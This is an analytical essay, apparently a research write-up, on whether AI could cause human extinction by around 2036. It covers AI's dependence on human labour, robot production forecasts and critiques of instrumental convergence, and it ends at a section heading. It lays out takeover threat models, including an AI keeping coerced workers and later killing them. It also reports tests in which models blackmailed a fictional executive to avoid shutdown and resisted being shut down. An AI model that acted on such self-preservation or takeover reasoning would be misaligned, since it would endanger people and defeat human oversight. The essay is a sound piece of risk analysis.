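An AI system that took control of the world would still depend on the people who mine ore, make chips, repair machines and run power stations. If it killed them before it had replaced them, it would stop working. An AI system with lasting goals therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive until it can do without them. The RAND team included an AI's ability to survive without people among its four requirements for extinction.

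In the near term, AI's dependence on people may be the strongest constraint on an AI deliberately causing human extinction. Software can improve in months, but mines, chip factories and power stations take years to build. An AI system might be able to deceive a government or help design a pathogen long before machines can replace a burnt-out electrical transformer without human help.

AI's dependence on people to keep it running wouldn't stop a person from using AI to kill. The terrorist in Noah Smith's supervirus scenario, for example, wouldn't care whether his AI kept running afterwards. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith worries much less about an army of robots, because he expects that for years AI will need people to act for it in the physical world.

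Dependence on people also would not stop an AI system that did not care about its own survival, perhaps because it could finish its task this week and had no reason to care about next year. And a system could be wrong about whether it could survive without people.

### The industrial chain

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone called a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She proposed it because people can't agree on what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means or whether it already exists. She says today's systems clearly lack the abilities they would need.

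The machines would have to do all of this work without people:

| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| Ore | Find, dig and transport quartz, copper, iron and many other minerals |
| Refining | Turn quartz into very pure silicon and ore into metal, and make the chemicals that factories use |
| Chips | Make silicon wafers, etch circuits into them with lithography machines, and build new lithography machines |
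| Power | Fuel, run and replace power stations and transmission lines |
| Data centres | Construct the buildings, install the chips and keep them cool |
| Robots | Make motors, sensors, batteries and hands, and assemble them |
| Repair | Find and fix faults in everything above, including the robots that do the repairs |

The stages form a loop, since robots dig the ore that goes into new robots, and a gap at any stage would eventually stop them all. How soon that happened would depend on what was in stock. Many power stations would shut down or run out of fuel within days or weeks. Chips can last for years, so an AI system with a warehouse of spares would have some time to learn how to make more.

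If chips last five years on average, AI systems would have to replace about a fifth of them every year just to keep the AI population from shrinking. Cotra adds that to grow for long, they would also have to discover new science, find new sources of power and raw materials, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI system that planned ahead might start small. A few data centres with their own solar panels, spare parts and repair robots would need far less than the present economy does, but the system would have to build the rest of the supply chain before the spares ran out. Cotra concedes that AI systems that lacked enough robots might find a creative solution. Nobody seems to have worked out how small this starting point could be.

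Whether AI could survive without people depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A system could have the skill to run every power station but be unable to do so because people hadn't given it the robots it needed. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI gaining the necessary abilities and becoming self-sufficient. AI companies and chip makers want to automate their own work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold them back for more than a couple of years.

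In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three further thresholds, based on what would happen to an industry's output if all the people left:

- At *adequacy*, machines can produce something by themselves, however slowly. Farming is still below this level, because without people its output would fall to zero.
- At *parity*, removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
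- At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left.

AI reaches supremacy in a field when human help no longer improves its work. This has already happened in chess, where a person assisting a computer adds nothing and may make it play worse. Once AI reached supremacy in producing AI, people would add nothing to mining, power generation or the manufacture of chips and robots. Cotra places this well beyond the point where AI could barely sustain itself without people. She thinks that by then every country would rely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

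An AI system that had only just become self-sufficient would still lose a great deal of output by killing everyone. That loss would give it a reason to keep people alive until it reached supremacy, when their work would no longer add to its output.

### Cotra and Lee on when it could happen

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She debated this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee puts the chance of such a population within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

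Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier robots have spread. Six years before the interview, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he predicted in writing that they would probably soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no great breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back.

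Lee's other example is self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now work, but he expects it will take years more before most taxis are driverless.

He thinks humanoid robots will follow the same pattern. After someone builds a prototype with all the relevant abilities of a human body, he expects another ten to twenty years to pass before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. That step alone would take at least Cotra's ten years, and he doesn't think the prototype exists yet.

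Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robot bodies. She suspects the main reason they are not very useful is that the AI controlling them is poor, which she thinks was also the main problem with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make the existing bodies useful. She expects physical skills to improve the way language skills did, when training on very broad data made AI better at conversation, coding and essay writing at around the same time.

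Lee thinks robot bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so there is little data to train an AI on. Others answer that self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

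Poor durability would be harder to design around. Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If production is steady and worn-out robots are not repaired, then:

robots at work ≈ robots built per year × years each one lasts

Making 10 million robots a year would sustain a workforce of about 830,000 if each robot lasted a month, and eventually 100 million if each lasted ten years. Repairs would raise the lower figure, but without people the robots would have to do the repairs too.

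They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as the settings a particular machine needs. Unlike humanity, an AI population could not survive those decades without new chips.

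Cotra thinks companies will train AI on these skills because it would be profitable. AI developers already want more chips than TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, can easily make. She also expects AI to get much better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error. The profit motive is strong in chip factories, but Collier points out that it may be weaker among their many suppliers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work, so her forecast depends heavily on those robots.

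Cotra also sees a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research until they had tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability, while Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop. The record of delivery robots and self-driving cars provides little evidence for or against this route, so this part of her forecast is the hardest to check.

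### Robots in late 2026

Both would watch how humanoid robots develop over the next few years. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of robots, even if the robots weren't very good, would be a sign that he was wrong.

Shipments of humanoid robots are rising. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* reports that IDC also found the average price had fallen from $37,000 to $29,600, and that it now expects shipments of 750,000 in 2030. Counts differ widely, and Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* that an industry committee put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000.

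But many of these robots do little useful work. Denain and Rivière (2026) warn in the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the growth rate may not last, because most demand so far comes from research and marketing.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts factory where about a dozen humanoids load and move parts. In a year they handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At one cycle per part, that worker could load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or just over six weeks of full-time work. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. According to the article, humanoids probably won't take over harder jobs in car making, such as welding and wiring, for at least eight years.

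Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has similar problems. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relayed a report in September that the robot's hands broke and its AI couldn't generalize. On 21 October Tesla announced that it had started production at its Fremont factory, on a line designed for a million robots a year, but it did not disclose how many it was making. Elon Musk doesn't expect to deliver any to other companies until about the end of 2027 (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). He has also said that the robot can't be allowed to wear out after a month, and that its AI needs much more work before it can handle open-ended tasks (La Opinión, 2026, *Tesla fabrica Optimus en California, pero ¿para qué servirá?*).

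Some robots already do work that AI depends on. A system from Flexiv, a maker of robotic arms, installs memory cards in a Shanghai factory, and AgiBot has demonstrated a robot that inserts optical modules inside data centres. These tasks are narrow, but Cotra would expect to see this kind of progress.

The number and price of robots so far support Cotra's view, but Lee's objection looks stronger for now. Self-sufficient AI would need robots that could keep one another working for years, and so far robots have had short working lives and hands that break.

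### How fast machines could multiply

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world could build if AI became able to do most manual work and demand jumped at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world now makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run this expansion and mostly leave out the possibility of robots building more robots.

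Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast an economy could grow if robots did build robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces every worker with robots and computers, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested all its output. If *g* is that growth rate, then:

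doubling time = ln 2 / g

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from Binder's longer series, gives the growth rate *g* as 0.56 a year if machines run normal working hours and 0.79 if they run around the clock, so the doubling times are about 15 and 11 months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he lets production methods change to suit machines, and his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

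Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. He also uses a simpler model in which investors put a share *s* of the economy's output into an automated sector every year. If *k* is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, the time until that sector matches the rest of the economy is:

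T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × k / s)

This takes about five years if *s* is 13% and about twelve if *s* is 0.1%. Because the time depends on the logarithm of *s*, a much smaller start adds only about seven years, but that delay would matter a great deal to anything that had to happen by 2036.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. But all these results assume that AI can already do the work. According to a forum post sharing Moorhouse's 2026 podcast interview with Binder, Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." Binder writes that current systems are not close to AGI and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job.

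Fast growth is also easier to achieve than survival without people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do that one. But if everyone died, nobody would do the remaining task, and production might stop.

An AI population would also die out if it couldn't replace its chips, even if it could make plenty of steel. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* thinks chip production could be the main bottleneck to growth, and Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs. That may be a good answer about growth, but it doesn't show that AI could survive without people, because a factory can stop for lack of a very cheap part.

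### How few people would be enough

Cotra thinks weaker milestones may matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency. In the Asterisk interview, she suggests one in which a thousand unskilled people keep an AI population going. They wear cameras and earpieces so the AI can tell them what to do, while millions of robots do nearly all the physical work.

Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society of people in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He considers even several thousand people far too few, because someone has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine there needs help, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole or squeeze through a crawl space to connect a cable. He suggests tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the number. Cotra also guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and would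 like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number shrinks.

AI's dependence on people protects the human species much better than it protects any particular person. If AI needed 10 million workers, it could in principle kill 99.9% of humanity and keep running, though it would have to protect those workers from whatever killed everyone else. The workers would also need food and medicine, and they would have to raise children to replace them.

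A few thousand workers would be much easier to control. Cotra notes that if AI systems needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for an AI takeover. An AI system could then kill almost everyone else, keep the workers it needed, and kill them too once it had better robots. It might also never kill those workers and simply rule over them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work, so their need for workers is little protection against permanent disempowerment.

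### Extinction by AI's own choice before 2036

Lee thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible in twenty years at the earliest. If he is right, an AI system would still need people to survive before 2036, so one that wanted to survive would have reason not to kill everyone by then. Extinction within ten years would have to be caused by humans, by an AI system that didn't mind ending itself, or by one that badly overestimated what it could do alone.

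Cotra's timeline leaves open the possibility of extinction before the deadline, but her forecast of better than 50% is only for AI becoming able to survive without people. The chance of extinction by this route is the chance of self-sufficiency multiplied by the chance that AI would then take control and kill everyone before the deadline. If the latter were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 50% chance of self-sufficiency would give a 2.5% chance of extinction, and a 1% chance of self-sufficiency would give 0.05%. The 2.5% figure is probably too high even on these assumptions, because AI that became self-sufficient late in 2035 would have only a few months to act.

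Building the robots would also take time. If this took about three years, as in Denain and Rivière's scenario, AI able to do nearly all physical work would have to arrive by about 2032 for there to be millions of capable robots by 2035. The robots would also have to last, and someone would have to automate the rare, unprofitable jobs as well as the common ones. None of this is physically impossible, but Cotra's date looks early given the robots of late 2026.

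Cotra suggests watching for an AI system taking steps towards self-sufficiency, which would be a sign that it was trying to take over. If it secretly built its own mines and chip factories, people would easily notice. But it might not need to act secretly, because companies would be building automated mines and factories anyway, for profit.

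## Whether those in control would kill everyone

An AI system that could run without people would no longer need to keep them alive, but that isn't a reason to kill them. Extinction still needs a motive, or at least indifference. Everyone could die for any of four reasons:

- A person wants everyone dead and uses AI to do it.
- An AI system wants everyone dead.
- Killing people helps an AI system take control or keep it.
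- An AI system uses up the land, air or materials that people need, and they die as a side effect.

An attacker's motive affects whether anyone survives. An attacker who kills to gain control could stop once nobody was able to resist, but one who wants everyone dead would keep hunting for survivors.

### People who wanted everyone dead

Very few people have tried to kill most of humanity, and those who did were incompetent. In 1972 police in Chicago arrested two college students who had founded a group called RISE. The students planned to kill most of the world's people with disease and then repopulate the planet with a few chosen friends. They had got as far as growing typhoid bacteria when some of their recruits reported them.

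By the early 1990s, the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a coming war would destroy much of the world. In 1993 his followers sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, and nobody fell ill. Their attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But Aum expected its own members to survive the end of the world, so even Aum isn't a clear case of a group that wanted everyone dead.

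More skilled attackers have usually wanted something other than mass killing. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. The FBI believed he wanted to revive support for his vaccine, which would have given him no reason to kill as many people as possible.

Some invented numbers show why the combination is so rare. Suppose one person in 100 million would kill everyone if they could, and one in 100,000 has the necessary skills. That gives 82 people with the motive and 82,000 with the skills. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is:

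8.2 billion × (1 / 100 million) × (1 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0008

An AI system that gave the skills to anyone who asked would raise that number to 82, but only if it were willing to help and a method of killing everyone existed.

Some people will certainly ask an AI to kill everyone. In 2023 an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, perhaps as a joke. It searched the Internet for nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing.

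Unlike lone terrorists, rulers already command the means of mass destruction. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and power supplies. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and other officials obstructed the order, and most of it was never carried out. A ruler who gave a similar order, but whose weapons and industry ran on obedient AI, would not need anyone's cooperation. This seems a more realistic route to extinction than an attack by a lone terrorist, although Hitler's order covered only Germany.

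### Why an AI might want power

An AI system could kill people without hating them. The classic argument, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

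Even an AI with a modest goal could have a use for unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would have no reason to stop if using the resources had no downside for it and it had no better use for them. People might get in its way, and their bodies and farmland contain materials it could use.

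Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this argument runs three claims together:

1. Power would help an AI achieve its goals, whatever they were.
2. The AI would therefore try to get power.
3. It would go on trying to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The first claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply the others. More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim requires showing that AI systems would care so little about people that they would accept any harm to them in order to gain power. Extinction requires a further argument, because a system could take all power from people and leave them alive.

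The usual evidence that AI systems might care so little comes from training that went wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants and put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

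That answer shows the model understood the moral problem, but it's weak evidence of what a model would do. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, leading models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, and some were willing to let him die. Google DeepMind researchers blamed confusing instructions for similar resistance to shutdown, and found that clearer instructions stopped it. Neither result comes close to a model pursuing power over humanity, so Thorstad is right that nobody has shown misalignment on the scale the argument needs.

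### What the mathematics can prove

Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals lead to power-seeking. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who count the futures open to an agent. In a simplified version, an agent that people shut down has one future, and an agent left running can choose among ten. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, its favourite future is equally likely to be any of the eleven, so the chance that it prefers shutdown is 1 in 11.

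Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains 90 states, the same reasoning gives a 90% chance that the agent will choose to go there permanently. So either the danger has an easy fix or counting futures is a poor way to predict behaviour, and Thorstad leans towards the second conclusion. Most people are unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her cross the road.

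In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what it would probably do. He finds only three general tendencies: to favour choices that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to favour choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek resources or stay alive. For example, an AI that only wanted to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

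Gallow also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. A person who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't choose either. Similarly, an AI with random desires might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to do either.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original idea. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and shows that on several versions of this definition most goals favour having more of it. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of situations. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers:

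- It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each.

Which power is greater depends on what the agent wants. An agent that likes every outcome but one should choose the first power, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the second leaves an 8.3% chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second power, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome, compared with 11% under the first.

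This uncertainty matters less for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, because such power is better than almost anything else for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about an AI with a good chance of controlling the world than about one with many strong rivals. But he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others.

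Two other papers question the argument for instrumental convergence. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an AI might have no reason to stop people from correcting it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

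The critics are right that nobody has proved that almost any goal would lead an AI to disempower humanity, let alone kill it. But a weak proof of danger isn't evidence of safety, and whether an AI would do either depends on the goals developers actually train into it. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry.

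### Goals pursued to the extreme

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a hospital paid for shorter waiting lists may make patients wait to join the list. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider a much more extreme version in *Extinction Risks from AI*. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" holds that almost any goal, pursued far enough, would end humanity.

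The argument has four steps. First, people cannot precisely define everything they care about, because ideas such as "happy" or "alive" are hard to express in exact terms. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to change its surroundings, since it could use almost anything as a resource. Third, people depend on those surroundings, so extreme changes would kill them. Fourth, a powerful enough AI would get around any restriction by using people, copying itself, dismantling the barrier or finding a way nobody had foreseen.

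Kovarik and his co-authors take no position on whether the law is true. They note that the law doesn't specify how far an AI would have to pursue its goal, so it could be true even if no real system ever went that far. The law also applies only to ruthless pursuit of a goal, whereas an AI might give up on a task after a reasonable effort, as people do.

They also doubt that anyone could test it. A model in which the AI has two buttons marked "help" and "harm" would be useless, because people can't define harm so neatly. A useful model would need an environment that the AI could take apart, outcomes that represent extinction, and some realistic way around restrictions. Such a model would probably be too complicated to analyse mathematically, and an experiment might require building a dangerous AI. They conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods whether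 or not the risk is real.

This fairly describes a difficulty, but it does not support a high estimate. It does help show what a mistaken goal would have to leave out. If an AI's goal gave even slight weight to people staying alive, pursuing it to the extreme might include keeping them alive, provided the AI's ideas of "people" and "alive" were close to ours.

### Whether greater intelligence would bring peace

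Bostrom's orthogonality thesis challenges the more hopeful argument that an AI much wiser than people would see no point in violence and would live peacefully alongside them. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means, which is as useful for cruel plans as for kind ones. An AI could understand that people want to live without caring whether they do. Bostrom sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would have the qualities people associate with wisdom, such as concern for others or a dislike of greed.

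The thesis implies that indifference is possible, but not that it is likely. Bostrom accepts that designers might be able to give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. Its intelligence could then make it safer, because it would better understand what they meant. But the hopeful argument works only if someone has already made the AI care.

Another version of the argument is that fighting is wasteful, so an intelligent AI might prefer to trade with people. That's a good reason to expect peace while people have something to offer or could do serious damage in a war. They would have less to offer, and could do less damage, as machines took over production and defence. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them. Horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the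 cost of their feed. Their survival came to depend on people's affection for them, and most of those that remain are kept because people enjoy riding them.

Bostrom adds that an AI might cooperate only while cooperation served its goal. Such an AI would change its behaviour as soon as it expected better results from destroying humanity. Years of peaceful coexistence would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do once people could no longer stop it.

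### The cost of sparing people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if somebody builds one under anything like current conditions (quoted in Gallow).

They argue that developers reward an AI's behaviour in training but don't directly choose the preferences behind it. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might want approving looks, bright colours or smooth movements of its arm. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who use contraception. In their view, a much more intelligent AI would find strange new ways to satisfy its preferences. Keeping people around wouldn't be the best way to get what it wanted, and it wouldn't be safe for the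 AI.

The comparison with evolution is only partly convincing. Evolution is an unplanned process with no way to test in advance how people would respond to contraception, while developers can choose what to reward and test AI in many unusual situations. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI will have a jumble of odd preferences, one of them might be for people to go on living. Their near-certainty that AI would kill everyone requires that none of these preferences give people enough weight to save them.

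Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks that AI systems might spare humanity even if they gave human survival only a small weight. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AI systems had already seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

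His main argument is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. If it wanted to expand through space, keeping people alive might delay it by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. With a delay that short, it would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted solar power could leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing. But it might still destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter.

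Cheapness doesn't create a motive, and Greenblatt suggests two ways an AI might get one. It might care a little about people because of its training. Or somebody else who cared might reward it for sparing them, such as an alien civilization that it expected to meet. He also includes deals between agents that can never communicate but can predict each other's choices, which philosophers call acausal trade. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%:

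0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

He gives three reasons why a slight motive might fail:

- The AI might be impatient. A month is nothing over billions of years, but it is almost 1% of a decade.
- Several AI systems might be racing each other, so that any one that slowed down for people would lose.
- The AI might simply never get around to it. People and organizations are very bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities that have little to do with their main work.

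Allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at these estimates, all of which assume a takeover:

| Cause of death | Wider deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys what people need to live | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| Killing to take power or keep it | about 25% of people die on average, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% |
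| AI actively wants people dead, or changes them so much that it amounts to death | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

A weaker AI system might kill more people to take power than a stronger one would. A system with overwhelming power could disarm people without killing many of them, but one only slightly stronger than people might have to kill a great many to be sure of winning. However, the weaker system would be more likely to need human allies and workers.

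The 85% is the most doubtful number in the calculation. A reader who commented on the notes puts the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10–15%, with only 1% for preferences that come from training. He argues that getting an AI to care about real people in the way we'd want would take so much success at alignment that there would probably be no takeover. An AI that had learned a distorted version of caring might fill its computers with simulated people who praised it. If we use 12% instead of 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to about 10%.

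Neither number is based on measurement. The reader's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would care about people as much as we'd like, but people could survive even if it cared much less than that. People who eat meat and clear forests also pay for nature reserves. But many species have died out because nobody with the power to save them cared enough, even when saving them would have been cheap.

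Greenblatt's 25% covers extinction at any time within 300 years of a takeover, so it is also not a near-term estimate. Industrial expansion might take a while to become deadly. The world now uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Damon Binder estimates that energy production would double twice in the first six years or so after full automation. That would bring it to 80 terawatts, and the waste heat would still be less than 0.1% of the absorbed sunlight. If production then doubled every year, waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight about ten years later, and most of the planet would be far too hot for people. It isn't plausible that the oceans would boil by 2036, though an AI might take over farmland or poison the air before waste heat became deadly.

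### Almost everyone or almost no one

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, admires Greenblatt's work but expects either nearly everyone or almost no one to die. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that AI keeps a tiny remnant alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die.

These chances cover the whole future with superintelligence, including futures without a takeover, so they can't be set directly beside Greenblatt's 25%. Levin says they imply that about 89% of people would die on average if there were a takeover. That works out if the first two groups are the takeovers and the middle group loses half its people:

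(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

On this reading, a takeover would have about a 78% chance of killing everyone or nearly everyone, which is three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction. Part of the gap arises because the 78% includes the scenario in which some humans survive in a zoo, which would not count as extinction.

Levin finds it hard to imagine an AI that cared enough about people to avoid killing them during a takeover, but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident afterwards. His best argument is that people would fight back. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and would either win or give the AI a reason to exterminate them.

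He also argues that defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He compares the result to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that.

The airliner comparison is weaker for a whole planet. One crash can kill everyone on an airliner, but people are scattered across the world, and even the worst wars, famines and plagues have killed only a fraction of humanity. The argument about resistance also assumes that people could still resist. An AI that already controlled every army might regard the survivors' anger as harmless. Levin's argument is more convincing for an AI that could reach everyone and still had reason to fear them.

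He also doubts that a hostile AI would calculate its interests as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. When current systems defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a confused or consciously malicious persona. A superintelligence with the same weakness might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. This makes the arguments that sparing people would take few resources, and that an AI would wait until it could survive without them, less reassuring.

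### Takeover and mass death are different claims

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, gives separate estimates for two events that people often treat as one. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete at 20%. A takeover accounts for only 11 of those 20 percentage points. The other 9 come from causes such as more destructive war or terrorism resulting from AI or the rapid changes that follow it.

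Christiano's estimates imply that most people survive in roughly half of AI takeovers, and that almost half of the probability of most people dying comes from scenarios without a takeover. The death of most people is also far short of extinction. Christiano says that his numbers change from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

His highest estimate is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building such AI. This is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for other mass deaths, and 15 for other lasting mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia. Futures in which most people are still alive account for more than half of the total.

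## Losing control for good without mass death

Tyrannies and unfair economies count as bounded harms because people usually overthrow or reform them eventually. Either could become an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever. The argument therefore depends heavily on permanence, because people have lived through such harms many times.

Suppose a regime has the same chance, *h*, of falling in any year. Its chance of lasting *T* years is:

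(1 − h)^T

A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average, and has about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to cut that annual chance to about 0.07%, and for a million years, to less than one in a million. AI would have to remove nearly everything that brings regimes down, because a regime that was merely more secure than the Soviet Union would still fall fairly soon by this standard.

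AI might permanently disempower humanity after a small group used it to seize power. People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power, if economies and governments gradually stopped needing them.

### Coups without supporters

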